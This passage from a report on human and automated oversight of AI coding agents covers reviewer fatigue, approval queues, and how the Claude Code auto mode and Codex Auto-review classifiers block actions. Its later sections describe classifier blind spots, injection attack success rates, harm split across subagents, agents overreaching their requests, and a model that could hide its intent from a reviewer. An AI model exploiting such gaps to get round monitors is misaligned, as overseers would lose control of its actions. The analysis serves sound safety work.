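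This last check makes better models a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that people learn to use them better. Someone who has worked with an agent for months may give it clearer instructions and more suitable tasks. The code they review would then improve with their experience, regardless of the date.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would have kept inspecting the code just as thoroughly. But comments are often objections, so better code would lead to fewer comments as well as more approvals, even if reviewers read every line. The study also did not measure reading time. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the pull request may have spent most of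 that time in a queue.

Separating the two explanations, better agents and overly relaxed reviewers, would require tracking the approved code and counting its faults. If experienced reviewers let through a larger share of the faulty changes they saw, they trusted the agents too much. At Anthropic, people reverted agent-written code about as often as handwritten code, which suggests that some trust is justified, but people can only revert faults they notice. From the review data alone, both explanations could be true, with agents improving and reviewers relaxing more than the improvement warranted.

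### What experienced users do instead

A person may also stop approving individual actions because they have decided to oversee the agent in another way. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

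Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure monitoring directly. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input.

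Users interrupt Claude for various reasons. A model classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by users of all levels. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent came when the user had enough help to continue alone. Many of these users were clearly paying attention, but mostly to whether the work was going well, and they may not have been looking for dangerous commands.

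This could explain why the same company's users can seem attentive in February and careless in August. Someone who judges the fortieth shell command badly can still be good at noticing that the agent has misunderstood the task. Interrupting the agent works when a misunderstanding develops over ten minutes, but a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS happens too fast to interrupt.

Anthropic's data also come only from interactive sessions, nearly all for software engineering, where people can test results before releasing them. Someone who turns on automatic approval for the maintenance agent's scheduled updater and then goes home has not moved to active monitoring.

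People can also intervene less because less is going wrong. This may have happened at Anthropic, where staff went from 5.4 interventions per Claude Code session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The experiment with paid testers supports this, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence because it depends on how many requests deserved a refusal. The table uses illustrative numbers for four reviewers who each receive 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

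| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Careful but overcautious | 80 | 220 | 97% |
| Refuses 3 percent at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, although the careful one stops 80 harmful requests and the random one stops 3. The reviewer who makes no mistakes approves more requests than either. A manager who set a target for refusals could easily end up with more reviewers like the random one.

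A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have improved, its instructions may have become clearer, or the reviewer may have stopped reading, perhaps from the fatigue and delivery pressure that Salerno and colleagues describe. Review times give some further evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people take longer when an agent's actions become more complex. But a practised reviewer might be faster for good reasons, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed defects despite putting in plenty of effort.

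For the maintenance agent's irreversible calls, the approval rate would be almost useless as a measure of attention. If one in a thousand of these calls is harmful (again an illustrative figure), an overseer who caught every harmful call and refused nothing else would refuse about one call every 333 hours of operation. Until the first refusal, their record would be identical to that of someone who approved everything without looking.

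## How often agents should ask and whose question comes first

Agents that work for the same person share that person's attention, so each question uses time that another agent may need. An agent that seems careful because it asks a lot can make the others slower and less safe.

Agents ask their overseers for permission or for information. An agent asking for permission has chosen an action and needs someone to accept or refuse it. An agent asking for information can't choose yet because it lacks a fact or a preference, such as which time zone a sales report should use. Anthropic's development kit for Claude agents sends both kinds of request through the same function, which pauses the agent until someone answers.

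An agent can often find missing information by itself in old tickets, tests or emails, but it should never grant itself permission. If nobody answers a request for permission, the system can treat the silence as a refusal, but an agent that asked which time zone to use still lacks the answer.

Many of the requests agents make to people are for information. Anthropic had a model classify why Claude Code stopped work in 500,000 completed turns. In 35 percent, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13 percent it asked about vague or incomplete instructions. It asked for approval before acting in only 11 percent, though the sample probably leaves out most permission prompts, which appear in the middle of a turn. In another 12 percent, it asked for missing credentials or access. Anyone who answers with a password also grants whatever the password allows, so the overseer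 should treat these as requests for permission, even though they look like questions about a fact.

### When more requests make oversight worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer of permission requests who becomes less reliable as reviews accumulate. If ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

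r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Turan sets the slope to 0.02 and r_min, the lowest possible reliability, to 0.2. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one falls to one half by the 50th request and to one fifth by the 65th, where it stays.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score, and any action that scores below a threshold runs without review. A dangerous action can get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to review, so fewer dangerous actions skip it, but the reviewer gets more tired.

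| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions makes about 60 of the decisions at the lowest reliability. If only 64 percent of the actions are escalated, the reviewer makes 80 decisions, and far fewer of them come late enough to be made at that reliability.

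Turan assumes the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. The data are also limited. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions, chose many of them for their difficulty, and counted two thirds as dangerous. When a language model labelled the same actions in three different reviewer roles, it marked 45 as safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. These limits make 64 percent a poor target for the share of actions that a team's agents escalate. The best share is presumably much lower in ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless.

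The model is more useful for showing how needless requests make oversight less reliable. Suppose the maintenance agent's overseer has a capacity of 25 reviews and doesn't recover during an eight-hour day (illustrative numbers). Reviewing only the 3 irreversible calls an hour makes 24 reviews, just within capacity. If the overseer also reviews the 30 reversible calls that reach outside the workspace, reliability hits its lowest level before the end of the second hour. For the next six hours, the overseer would catch only one in five harmful irreversible calls.

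*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a filter with a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless. The maintenance agent makes 4,800 calls in eight hours, so a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of them would produce about 48 needless requests, nearly twice the overseer's capacity. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which sending people selected cases instead of every case raised the detection rate by about 15 percent at the same rate of false alarms. This result gives Turan's argument some support from outside the simulation.

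In Turan's formula, the review of a dangerous action is made worse only by the reviews that come before it. An overseer who can't reduce the number of requests can therefore still gain by reviewing the riskiest ones first. This works only for requests that have already arrived, and it requires a reasonable guess about which are risky.

### Whether to search, work or ask

An agent that lacks information has more options than one that lacks permission. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one human overseer. Each agent has its own task and lacks one fact. In the paper's main example, a manager has delegated several purchases, and the agents don't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept.

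In each period, an agent can either search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while it waits. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. A task is complete when the agent has found the fact and finished the other work.

The records may not contain the fact at all. Let p be the chance that they do, and α the chance that one search finds the fact if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

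q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k).

The numerator is the chance that the fact is in the records, that k searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that k searches fail, either because they miss the fact or because it isn't there. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After one failure, the next search's chance of success is 0.15 / 0.70, or about 0.21. After two, it is 0.075 / 0.55, or about 0.14. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't in the records.

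Suppose the agent has no other work left and its question is already waiting. If the manager is away, another search is worth making when

q(k) × (η + w / a) > c,

where η is the cost of the manager's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the manager is available in a given period, and c is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of 1 / a periods. With η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should give up after five failures. If the manager were available in only one period in ten, it should keep going until seven searches had failed.

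Whether an agent should ask at all depends heavily on the cost of interrupting the manager. In the same example, where each period of delay costs 1, the agent should ask immediately if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if it costs 8.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching takes time away from that work. In one of their examples, giving the agent one unit of other work raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. Letting agents withdraw questions can also lead them to ask sooner, since an agent that can still search after asking loses less by asking early. In that example, withdrawal also lowers the total cost, from 3.60 to 3.55. A low number of questions is thus a poor sign that an agent uses its overseer's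 attention well.

### Why the order depends on the other questions

Wang and colleagues prove that when several questions are waiting, no score based only on a question's own task, such as its urgency, always identifies the right one to answer first.

The counterexample has three tasks. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. The probability that the records contain the missing fact is 75 percent for A, 10 percent for B and zero for C, and one search is enough to find out whether they do. The person is always available.

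If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 rather than 6.135. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.360 rather than 7.650. While the person answers B, A's agent can search, and it will probably find its fact and leave the person free to answer C. If the person answered A first, B and C would probably both still need an answer. Because the best order for A and B depends on whether C is waiting, giving each question a fixed score can't produce the best order in both cases.

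A third task rarely changes which of two others an overseer should answer first. Wang and colleagues generated 3,942 sets of three similar tasks in which one of the first two clearly deserved an answer before the other. Adding the third task reversed that order in 2.0 percent of sets and changed the best decision in only 0.8 percent. An overseer can probably do well by first answering the questions where delay would do the most harm, and leaving for later those the agents are likely to resolve themselves.

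### How the pairwise policy works

Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical as tasks are added, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. Let V_i be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had the person to itself, and V_ij the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share the person. The difference,

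Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j,

is the price of sharing attention. Suppose two agents have nothing left to do and only the person can help them. Delay costs 4 a period for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the more expensive one first, and the other then waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

The policy estimates the cost of the whole set of tasks by adding the single-task costs and the pairwise costs. In each period, it compares plans for which agents search, which work, and which question the person answers, then chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs. The policy therefore accounts for the delay that one agent's question causes the others.

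Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their facts, and within a factor of two of optimal when no search can succeed. They also test it on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum |
| --- | --- |
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% |
| The same method without the price of sharing | 1.24% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% |
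| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from sensibly weighing searching against asking. Taking account of the other agents adds only about one percentage point on average, but it prevents some bad cases. The worst result without the price of sharing was 21 percent above the optimum, compared with 1.87 percent for the pairwise policy. The price of sharing also saved more in larger groups, with savings of 12.1 percent in simulations with 48 tasks and 2.3 percent with four.

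In a case study, Wang and colleagues had agents running an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, choose suppliers for four purchases at a time, with a script playing the person. The agents had to pick the cheapest supplier that met a delivery limit, which they had to work out from packets of documents full of drafts, superseded versions and requirements for other purchases. They made no mistakes at any step, so differences in cost came only from how each policy coordinated them.

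When searches were expensive and the person was always available, the pairwise policy did no better than always asking, because asking was always the right choice. When searches were still expensive but the person was available a quarter of the time, it saved an average of 11.2 percent over the version without the price of sharing. That version never searched, because a search with a 24 percent chance of success wasn't worth its cost to one agent alone. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches per set and needed 3.0 answers instead of 4.0. There were only ten sets and the savings varied widely, but the model predicts a similar average saving, 9.4 percent.

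The policy assumes that every successful search returns the right answer, that no agent acts on a guess, and that the system has good estimates of p, α and a. These conditions are hard to meet in practice. When Wang and colleagues set the availability estimate 0.2 too low, the policy's worst result was 10.3 percent above the optimum, and the simpler version did better on average. Their model also assumes that the person never tires. If each answer makes the next one less reliable, as Turan assumes, a question reduces the other agents' accuracy as well as delaying them, and agents should probably search more than they would under the policy.

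### Answers that come too late

How much a delay hurts also depends on what the agent does in the meantime. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and gave it to the agent at set points during the work. Until then, the agent worked without it.

On a benchmark of tool use, agents were counted as successful if they completed a task at least once in three tries. Agents missing a goal succeeded 40 percent of the time if they never learned it, 78 percent if they learned it a tenth of the way through, and 50 percent if they learned it three tenths of the way through. A missing data source was less urgent. Agents succeeded 46 percent of the time if they got the answer a tenth of the way through, 36 percent if they got it halfway through, and 33 percent if they never got it. Getting the answer nine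 tenths of the way through was worse than never getting it, and lowered success to 25 percent.

These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a tenth of the way through means after the first or second action. Each category also had few tasks. Still, it seems that agents should ask about the goal before starting work but can often wait to ask about an input.

The models did not time their questions this way. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but an overseer can avoid the problem by having the orchestrator settle the goal before it starts any subagents.

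Answering questions in order of arrival is a poor rule. If a coding subagent has just started and doesn't know what it should build, its question should go ahead of an older one about which log file to read. If that subagent can't do anything useful without the answer, it should stop and wait. The answer will still be useful when it arrives, and the delay will only lose time.

### Designing the queue

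An overseer can compare requests only if they all appear in one place. Dreadnode's *Prompts & approvals*, the documentation for a program that runs AI agents, describes a single list of sessions with one badge for those waiting for approval and another for those waiting for information. For the maintenance agent, each entry should also state which loop sent the request, what work it holds up, and what will happen if nobody answers.

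A shared queue can also merge duplicate questions. Wang and colleagues treat tasks as independent, but the maintenance agent's four coding subagents might all need to know whether the software must still support an old database. The overseer should answer this once, and the system should send the answer to all four. Anthropic's development kit makes this harder, because subagents can't currently send clarifying questions to the user. A subagent has to guess or mention the gap in its final report, when the answer may be much less useful.

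A less urgent request sometimes needs more careful attention than an urgent one. Suppose the maintenance agent wants to email 2,000 customers about a change planned for next week. The email can safely wait at its approval gate, so a queue sorted by how much harm a delay would do would put it near the bottom, and the overseer might reach it at the end of a tiring day. It would be better to reserve time for such requests early in the day or after a break, and use the rest of the day for urgent ones.

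Agents should be able to withdraw a question, and the queue should not send an alert for each new one, because an alert interrupts the overseer even if the agent withdraws the question a minute later. If questions wait silently until the overseer next looks, agents can ask early and keep searching with little disruption. The log should record where the agent found its answer, since a real search, unlike one in the model, can turn up an outdated document.

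Batching questions saves time because the overseer has to get back into the task only once. If that takes 2 minutes and each answer takes 1 (illustrative figures), four questions take 12 minutes separately and 6 minutes together. Anthropic's kit lets an agent put up to four multiple-choice questions in one request. Wang and colleagues leave batching out of their model, but suggest that agents should have their questions ready when a person starts a session. When permission requests are batched, a single "approve all" button can lead the overseer to judge four different actions by the first one. Batching permissions makes sense only when the actions come from one decision, such as a decision to file a thousand tickets from the same template.

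An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer if it can tell which parts of the task don't depend on that answer. Wang and colleagues assume it can, but the agents in the experiment by Gulati and colleagues often built on a wrong assumption. Anthropic's kit pauses the agent until the answer arrives, which is the cautious approach. A developer can also have the program save its state, exit and resume later, which frees the computer, but the agent still does no other work in the meantime. The maintenance agent loses less from such a pause than an agent with only one loop would, because its other loops can continue.

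Finally, the system needs a default for when nobody answers, which for permission requests should normally be refusal. Dreadnode's program has an unattended mode that automatically refuses every request, including requests for information, and the agent then either picks a default itself or abandons that part of the task. Automatic refusal is sensible when the agent wants to run a command but risky when it has a question, because it may choose badly and nobody will know that it had to choose. For questions, a better default would be for the agent to continue only if the choice is reversible, record its guess, and leave the question in the queue.

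Doing nothing can also cause harm. If the maintenance agent's updater asks at 2 a.m. whether it may restart a server to fix a security flaw, refusal leaves the flaw open until morning. The overseer should decide such cases in advance, for example by allowing a restart at night if the flaw is severe and the updater has tested a way to reverse the change.

### Slowing agents down when requests pile up

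A good queue still fails if requests arrive faster than the overseer can judge them. The overseer can then let the queue grow or spend less time on each request, and a growing queue creates pressure to rush.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government's industry department, proposes slowing the agents instead. An organisation sets the maximum number of reviews each reviewer can sustain in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must introduce delays, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. To detect overload, the organisation tracks how long requests have been waiting, how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour and how long each approval takes.

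*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter response to an agent that sends many escalations, which is to narrow what the agent may do or add a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope removes the source of the requests. A second approver helps if they have time to spare, but having two busy people review every request would double the attention each one takes.

Suppose the maintenance agent's overseer can spend 20 minutes an hour on approvals and each takes 2 minutes, so the limit is 10 an hour (illustrative numbers). The 3 irreversible calls fit easily within that limit. Approving all 33 calls that reach outside the workspace would take 66 minutes, so the overseer would have to slow the agent to less than a third of its normal rate of outside calls.

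When a surge of requests from one loop exceeds the limit, the system should first pause that loop, at a point where it won't leave a job half finished. If a coding subagent suddenly sends 20 requests, for example, it has probably misunderstood its task or lacks a permission it needs. Reid and colleagues suggest pausing the lowest-priority loop, but if that is the updater, the subagent's problem would remain. A limit also gives some protection against anyone who deliberately overloads a reviewer to get a harmful action approved.

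The framework doesn't give a number for the limit, and Turan's capacities are assumptions, so each organisation has to find its own. Paused agents produce nothing, which gives everyone who depends on their output a reason to argue for a higher limit. People who aren't under pressure to deliver the agents' work should therefore set the limit.

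## What automated reviewers can take over

Most requests in an overseer's queue are harmless, and software can answer many of them. An *automated reviewer* is a separate model or set of rules that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's actions before they run. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review.

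### How auto mode handles a tool call

Suppose one of the maintenance agent's coding subagents tries to delete a large set of old log files from shared cloud storage. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, Claude Code first checks the call against fixed rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule normally lets it run without review. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows calls that only read something or that edit files in the working directory, except for a few protected files. It sends all other calls, including this deletion, to the classifier.

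Fixed rules are predictable, but they match the wording of a command rather than its effect. According to Anthropic, an ask rule for `git push`, which uploads code, doesn't catch the same command with an extra option in the middle. A narrow allow rule can also let a destructive option through. Teams can suspend their allow rules for shell commands during auto mode so that the classifier checks nearly all of these commands, but this slows each one slightly.

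The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for lookups such as file reads. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic wants to keep the agent from persuading it to allow a bad action. It also doesn't receive tool output, which may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. But when Anthropic included the missing text, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

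The classifier works in two passes. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second pass reasons through the same material before deciding.

The classifier's only built-in absolute rule covers data exfiltration, such as sending source code or passwords to an outside service. The user's consent can't override it, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Other rules, which cover actions such as production deployments and mass deletion in cloud storage, can be overridden by an exception in the settings or a specific instruction. The subagent's deletion would go ahead only if such an exception or instruction covered it.

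An organisation that writes its own list without including the defaults discards even the absolute rule. A restriction that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", is less reliable. The classifier enforces it, but Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule, so it can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation. If an action must never run, an administrator should write a deny rule, which applies before the classifier.

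When the classifier blocks a call, the agent usually receives the name of the rule and looks for another way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Approving the action in that prompt turns auto mode back on.

If a scheduled run has nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't go ahead, but the agent keeps working. The maintenance agent's updater could therefore hit one block after another all night without stopping or reaching the overseer.

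### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that reviews Codex's requests to go outside its sandbox, for example to reach a blocked website or write outside the permitted folders. The reviewer answers only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, and it doesn't check anything Codex can already do inside the sandbox.

This reviewer receives more than Claude Code's classifier does. Besides the user's messages and the relevant tool calls, it gets the tools' output and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out where a job's name came from, but it is exposed to the kinds of text that Anthropic removes from its classifier's input.

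When the automated reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent has to find a safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

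*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found a safer route after 4 of the denials and asked the user after the other 3.

At the maintenance agent's pace of 600 calls an hour, 10,000 actions would take nearly 17 hours. If the same proportions held, the overseer would answer about 43 requests an hour without the reviewer and one every five or six hours with it. The sandbox also saves a lot of work, because 93 percent of the actions needed no answer from anyone. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

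Users can undermine automated review with broad rules that let commands run outside the sandbox unreviewed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with the safeguards off. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex inside a sandbox, so it doesn't rely on the reviewer alone.

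### Evidence from real sessions and tests

The main evidence for auto mode from real use comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged between May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of the flagged auto mode sessions.

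The flagging makes these figures hard to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that serious harm occurred in 10 of 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the pipeline flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally safe. The pipeline could also have distorted the comparison in the other direction.

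Users also chose their mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to work on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions carry more chances for serious harm than auto mode sessions, regardless of who or what reviews the actions.

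The 2.4 percent is the share of suspicious sessions in which serious harm occurred. It doesn't measure how often auto mode misses a harmful action. A miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer allows, so calculating it also requires counting the harmful actions the reviewer blocked. Serious harm is presumably much rarer in sessions that nobody flagged.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, measured the classifier's miss rate by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

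Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. If the unseen attacks also started at 12 percent, their miss rate would now be nearly 8 percent, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate on real work, because Apollo built its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

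The miss rate on real work isn't necessarily lower. In Anthropic's test of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it left out any that nobody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases of overreach, so it missed just under 10 percent.

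Anthropic also commissioned a test of whether hostile instructions could take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, which suggests that the review setup stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

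### How much work remains for the overseer

Suppose an automated reviewer checks all 600 of the maintenance agent's calls each hour. Suppose also that one call in 1,000 is harmful, and that the reviewer flags 89 percent of harmful calls and 1 percent of harmless ones. The 89 percent is the share of harmful calls that auto mode flagged in the study with paid testers, and the other numbers are illustrative.

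There are then 0.6 harmful calls an hour, and the reviewer flags 0.6 × 0.89, or about 0.53 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 599.4 harmless calls, or about 5.99. If it escalates everything it flags, the overseer receives about 6.5 calls an hour. About 8 percent of these (0.53 / 6.53) are harmful.

At 2 minutes each, these calls would take the overseer 13 minutes an hour to review. Reviewing the 3 irreversible calls as well would bring the total to 19 minutes, just within the 20 minutes an hour that the overseer could spare in the earlier example.

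Harmful calls may also be easier to recognise, because they make up about one in 12 of the calls the overseer reviews, rather than one in 1,000. But the other 11 are false alarms, so the overseer could start approving calls by habit. If only one call in 10,000 were harmful, the overseer would still receive about 6 calls an hour, but fewer than 1 percent would be harmful.

The table uses the error rates that Anthropic measured for the earlier version of auto mode, with the same number of calls and the same share of harmful calls as above.

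| Reviewer | Harmful calls caught | False alarms | Calls flagged per hour | Flagged calls that are harmful | Average time between misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 89% | 1% | 6.5 | 8% | 15 hours |
| Auto mode's first pass alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 51.5 | 1% | 25 hours |
| Both passes | 83% | 0.4% | 2.9 | 17% | 10 hours |

The second pass makes the overseer's load manageable, but it lets through some harmful calls that the first pass caught. For the few actions that could do the most damage, a team might prefer the stricter first pass, since 8.5 percent of so few actions would add little to the overseer's load.

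If reviewers like the paid testers had the final say on flagged calls, the share of dangerous commands stopped would fall from 89 to 13 percent, because the testers approved most of what the classifier blocked. People who knew that a call had been flagged would presumably do better than the testers, who had no such warning. Still, a flagged call should normally stay blocked unless the overseer has a good reason to allow it.

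Auto mode mostly works this way, because a blocked call goes back to the agent first. If blocks from all seven of the maintenance agent's loops counted towards one session's total, the total would reach 20 in about three hours. The overseer would then get a prompt about the 20th blocked call, which is probably harmless. A harmful attempt among the first 19 would be in the list of recent blocks, where the overseer might never look.

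### Shared blind spots

A reviewer that resembles the agent may make the same mistakes. Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 but can fall back to the session's model when Sonnet 5 is unavailable. Codex's reviewer is a Codex agent.

In most of the earlier classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the shared history. This gives some reason for concern, because an agent that overwrites the history after this request has probably misread it in the same way.

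The same version of the classifier missed 17 percent of Claude's real overreaching actions, but only 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The gap may arise because a similar model has trouble recognising Claude's real mistakes, or because the real cases were more ambiguous. The classifier also reads the same project instructions as the agent, so a mistake in them can mislead both.

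Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer helps even when its model is similar to the main agent's. The main agent is trying to finish a task, so it may treat an approval request as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to judge the action. They also found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and what users wanted. Teams can also use a different model for the reviewer.

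These measures probably reduce shared mistakes without eliminating them. A deny rule or a narrow credential protects better against a misreading, because it works regardless of what either model believes the user meant. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

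### Harm spread over several calls

A reviewer that considered each call alone could easily miss a harmful sequence like the one with the supplier invoices, so both products give the reviewer some of the agent's history. Anthropic also instructs its classifier to treat a chain of commands as one action and to judge a script the agent wrote by what the script would do.

A harmful job often needs several actions, which gives the reviewer several chances to stop it. In one test, Trębacz and colleagues counted a harmful run as caught if Auto-review would reject any action in it, and by that measure it caught 96.1 percent. This may overstate the protection, because rejecting a later action doesn't help if an earlier one has already done the damage.

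The reviewers' information is also incomplete. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool output, so it may not detect that a file contains customer records. Codex's reviewer can receive that output, but it runs only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox. Neither approach works well when one subagent copies the records and another sends them, because the evidence is split between their histories. The checks when work passes between agents only partly solve this problem. It would be safer for a person to approve any file the maintenance agent sends outside the company, whichever loop sends it.

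### When people stop checking the reviewer

People tend to monitor a machine less when it rarely fails, and auto mode gives them fewer occasions to look. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, said employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning.

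Auto mode sacrifices little oversight if the user was already approving nearly everything without reading it, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully. The hope is that people will use the time they save to check the actions that matter most.

Some of Vorwerck's interviewees limit automated approval when Claude's actions affect other people. The engineer at Nuro returns to manual approval when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, and the manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Vorwerck's article promotes auto mode through interviews with satisfied customers, so it can't show how common these habits are.

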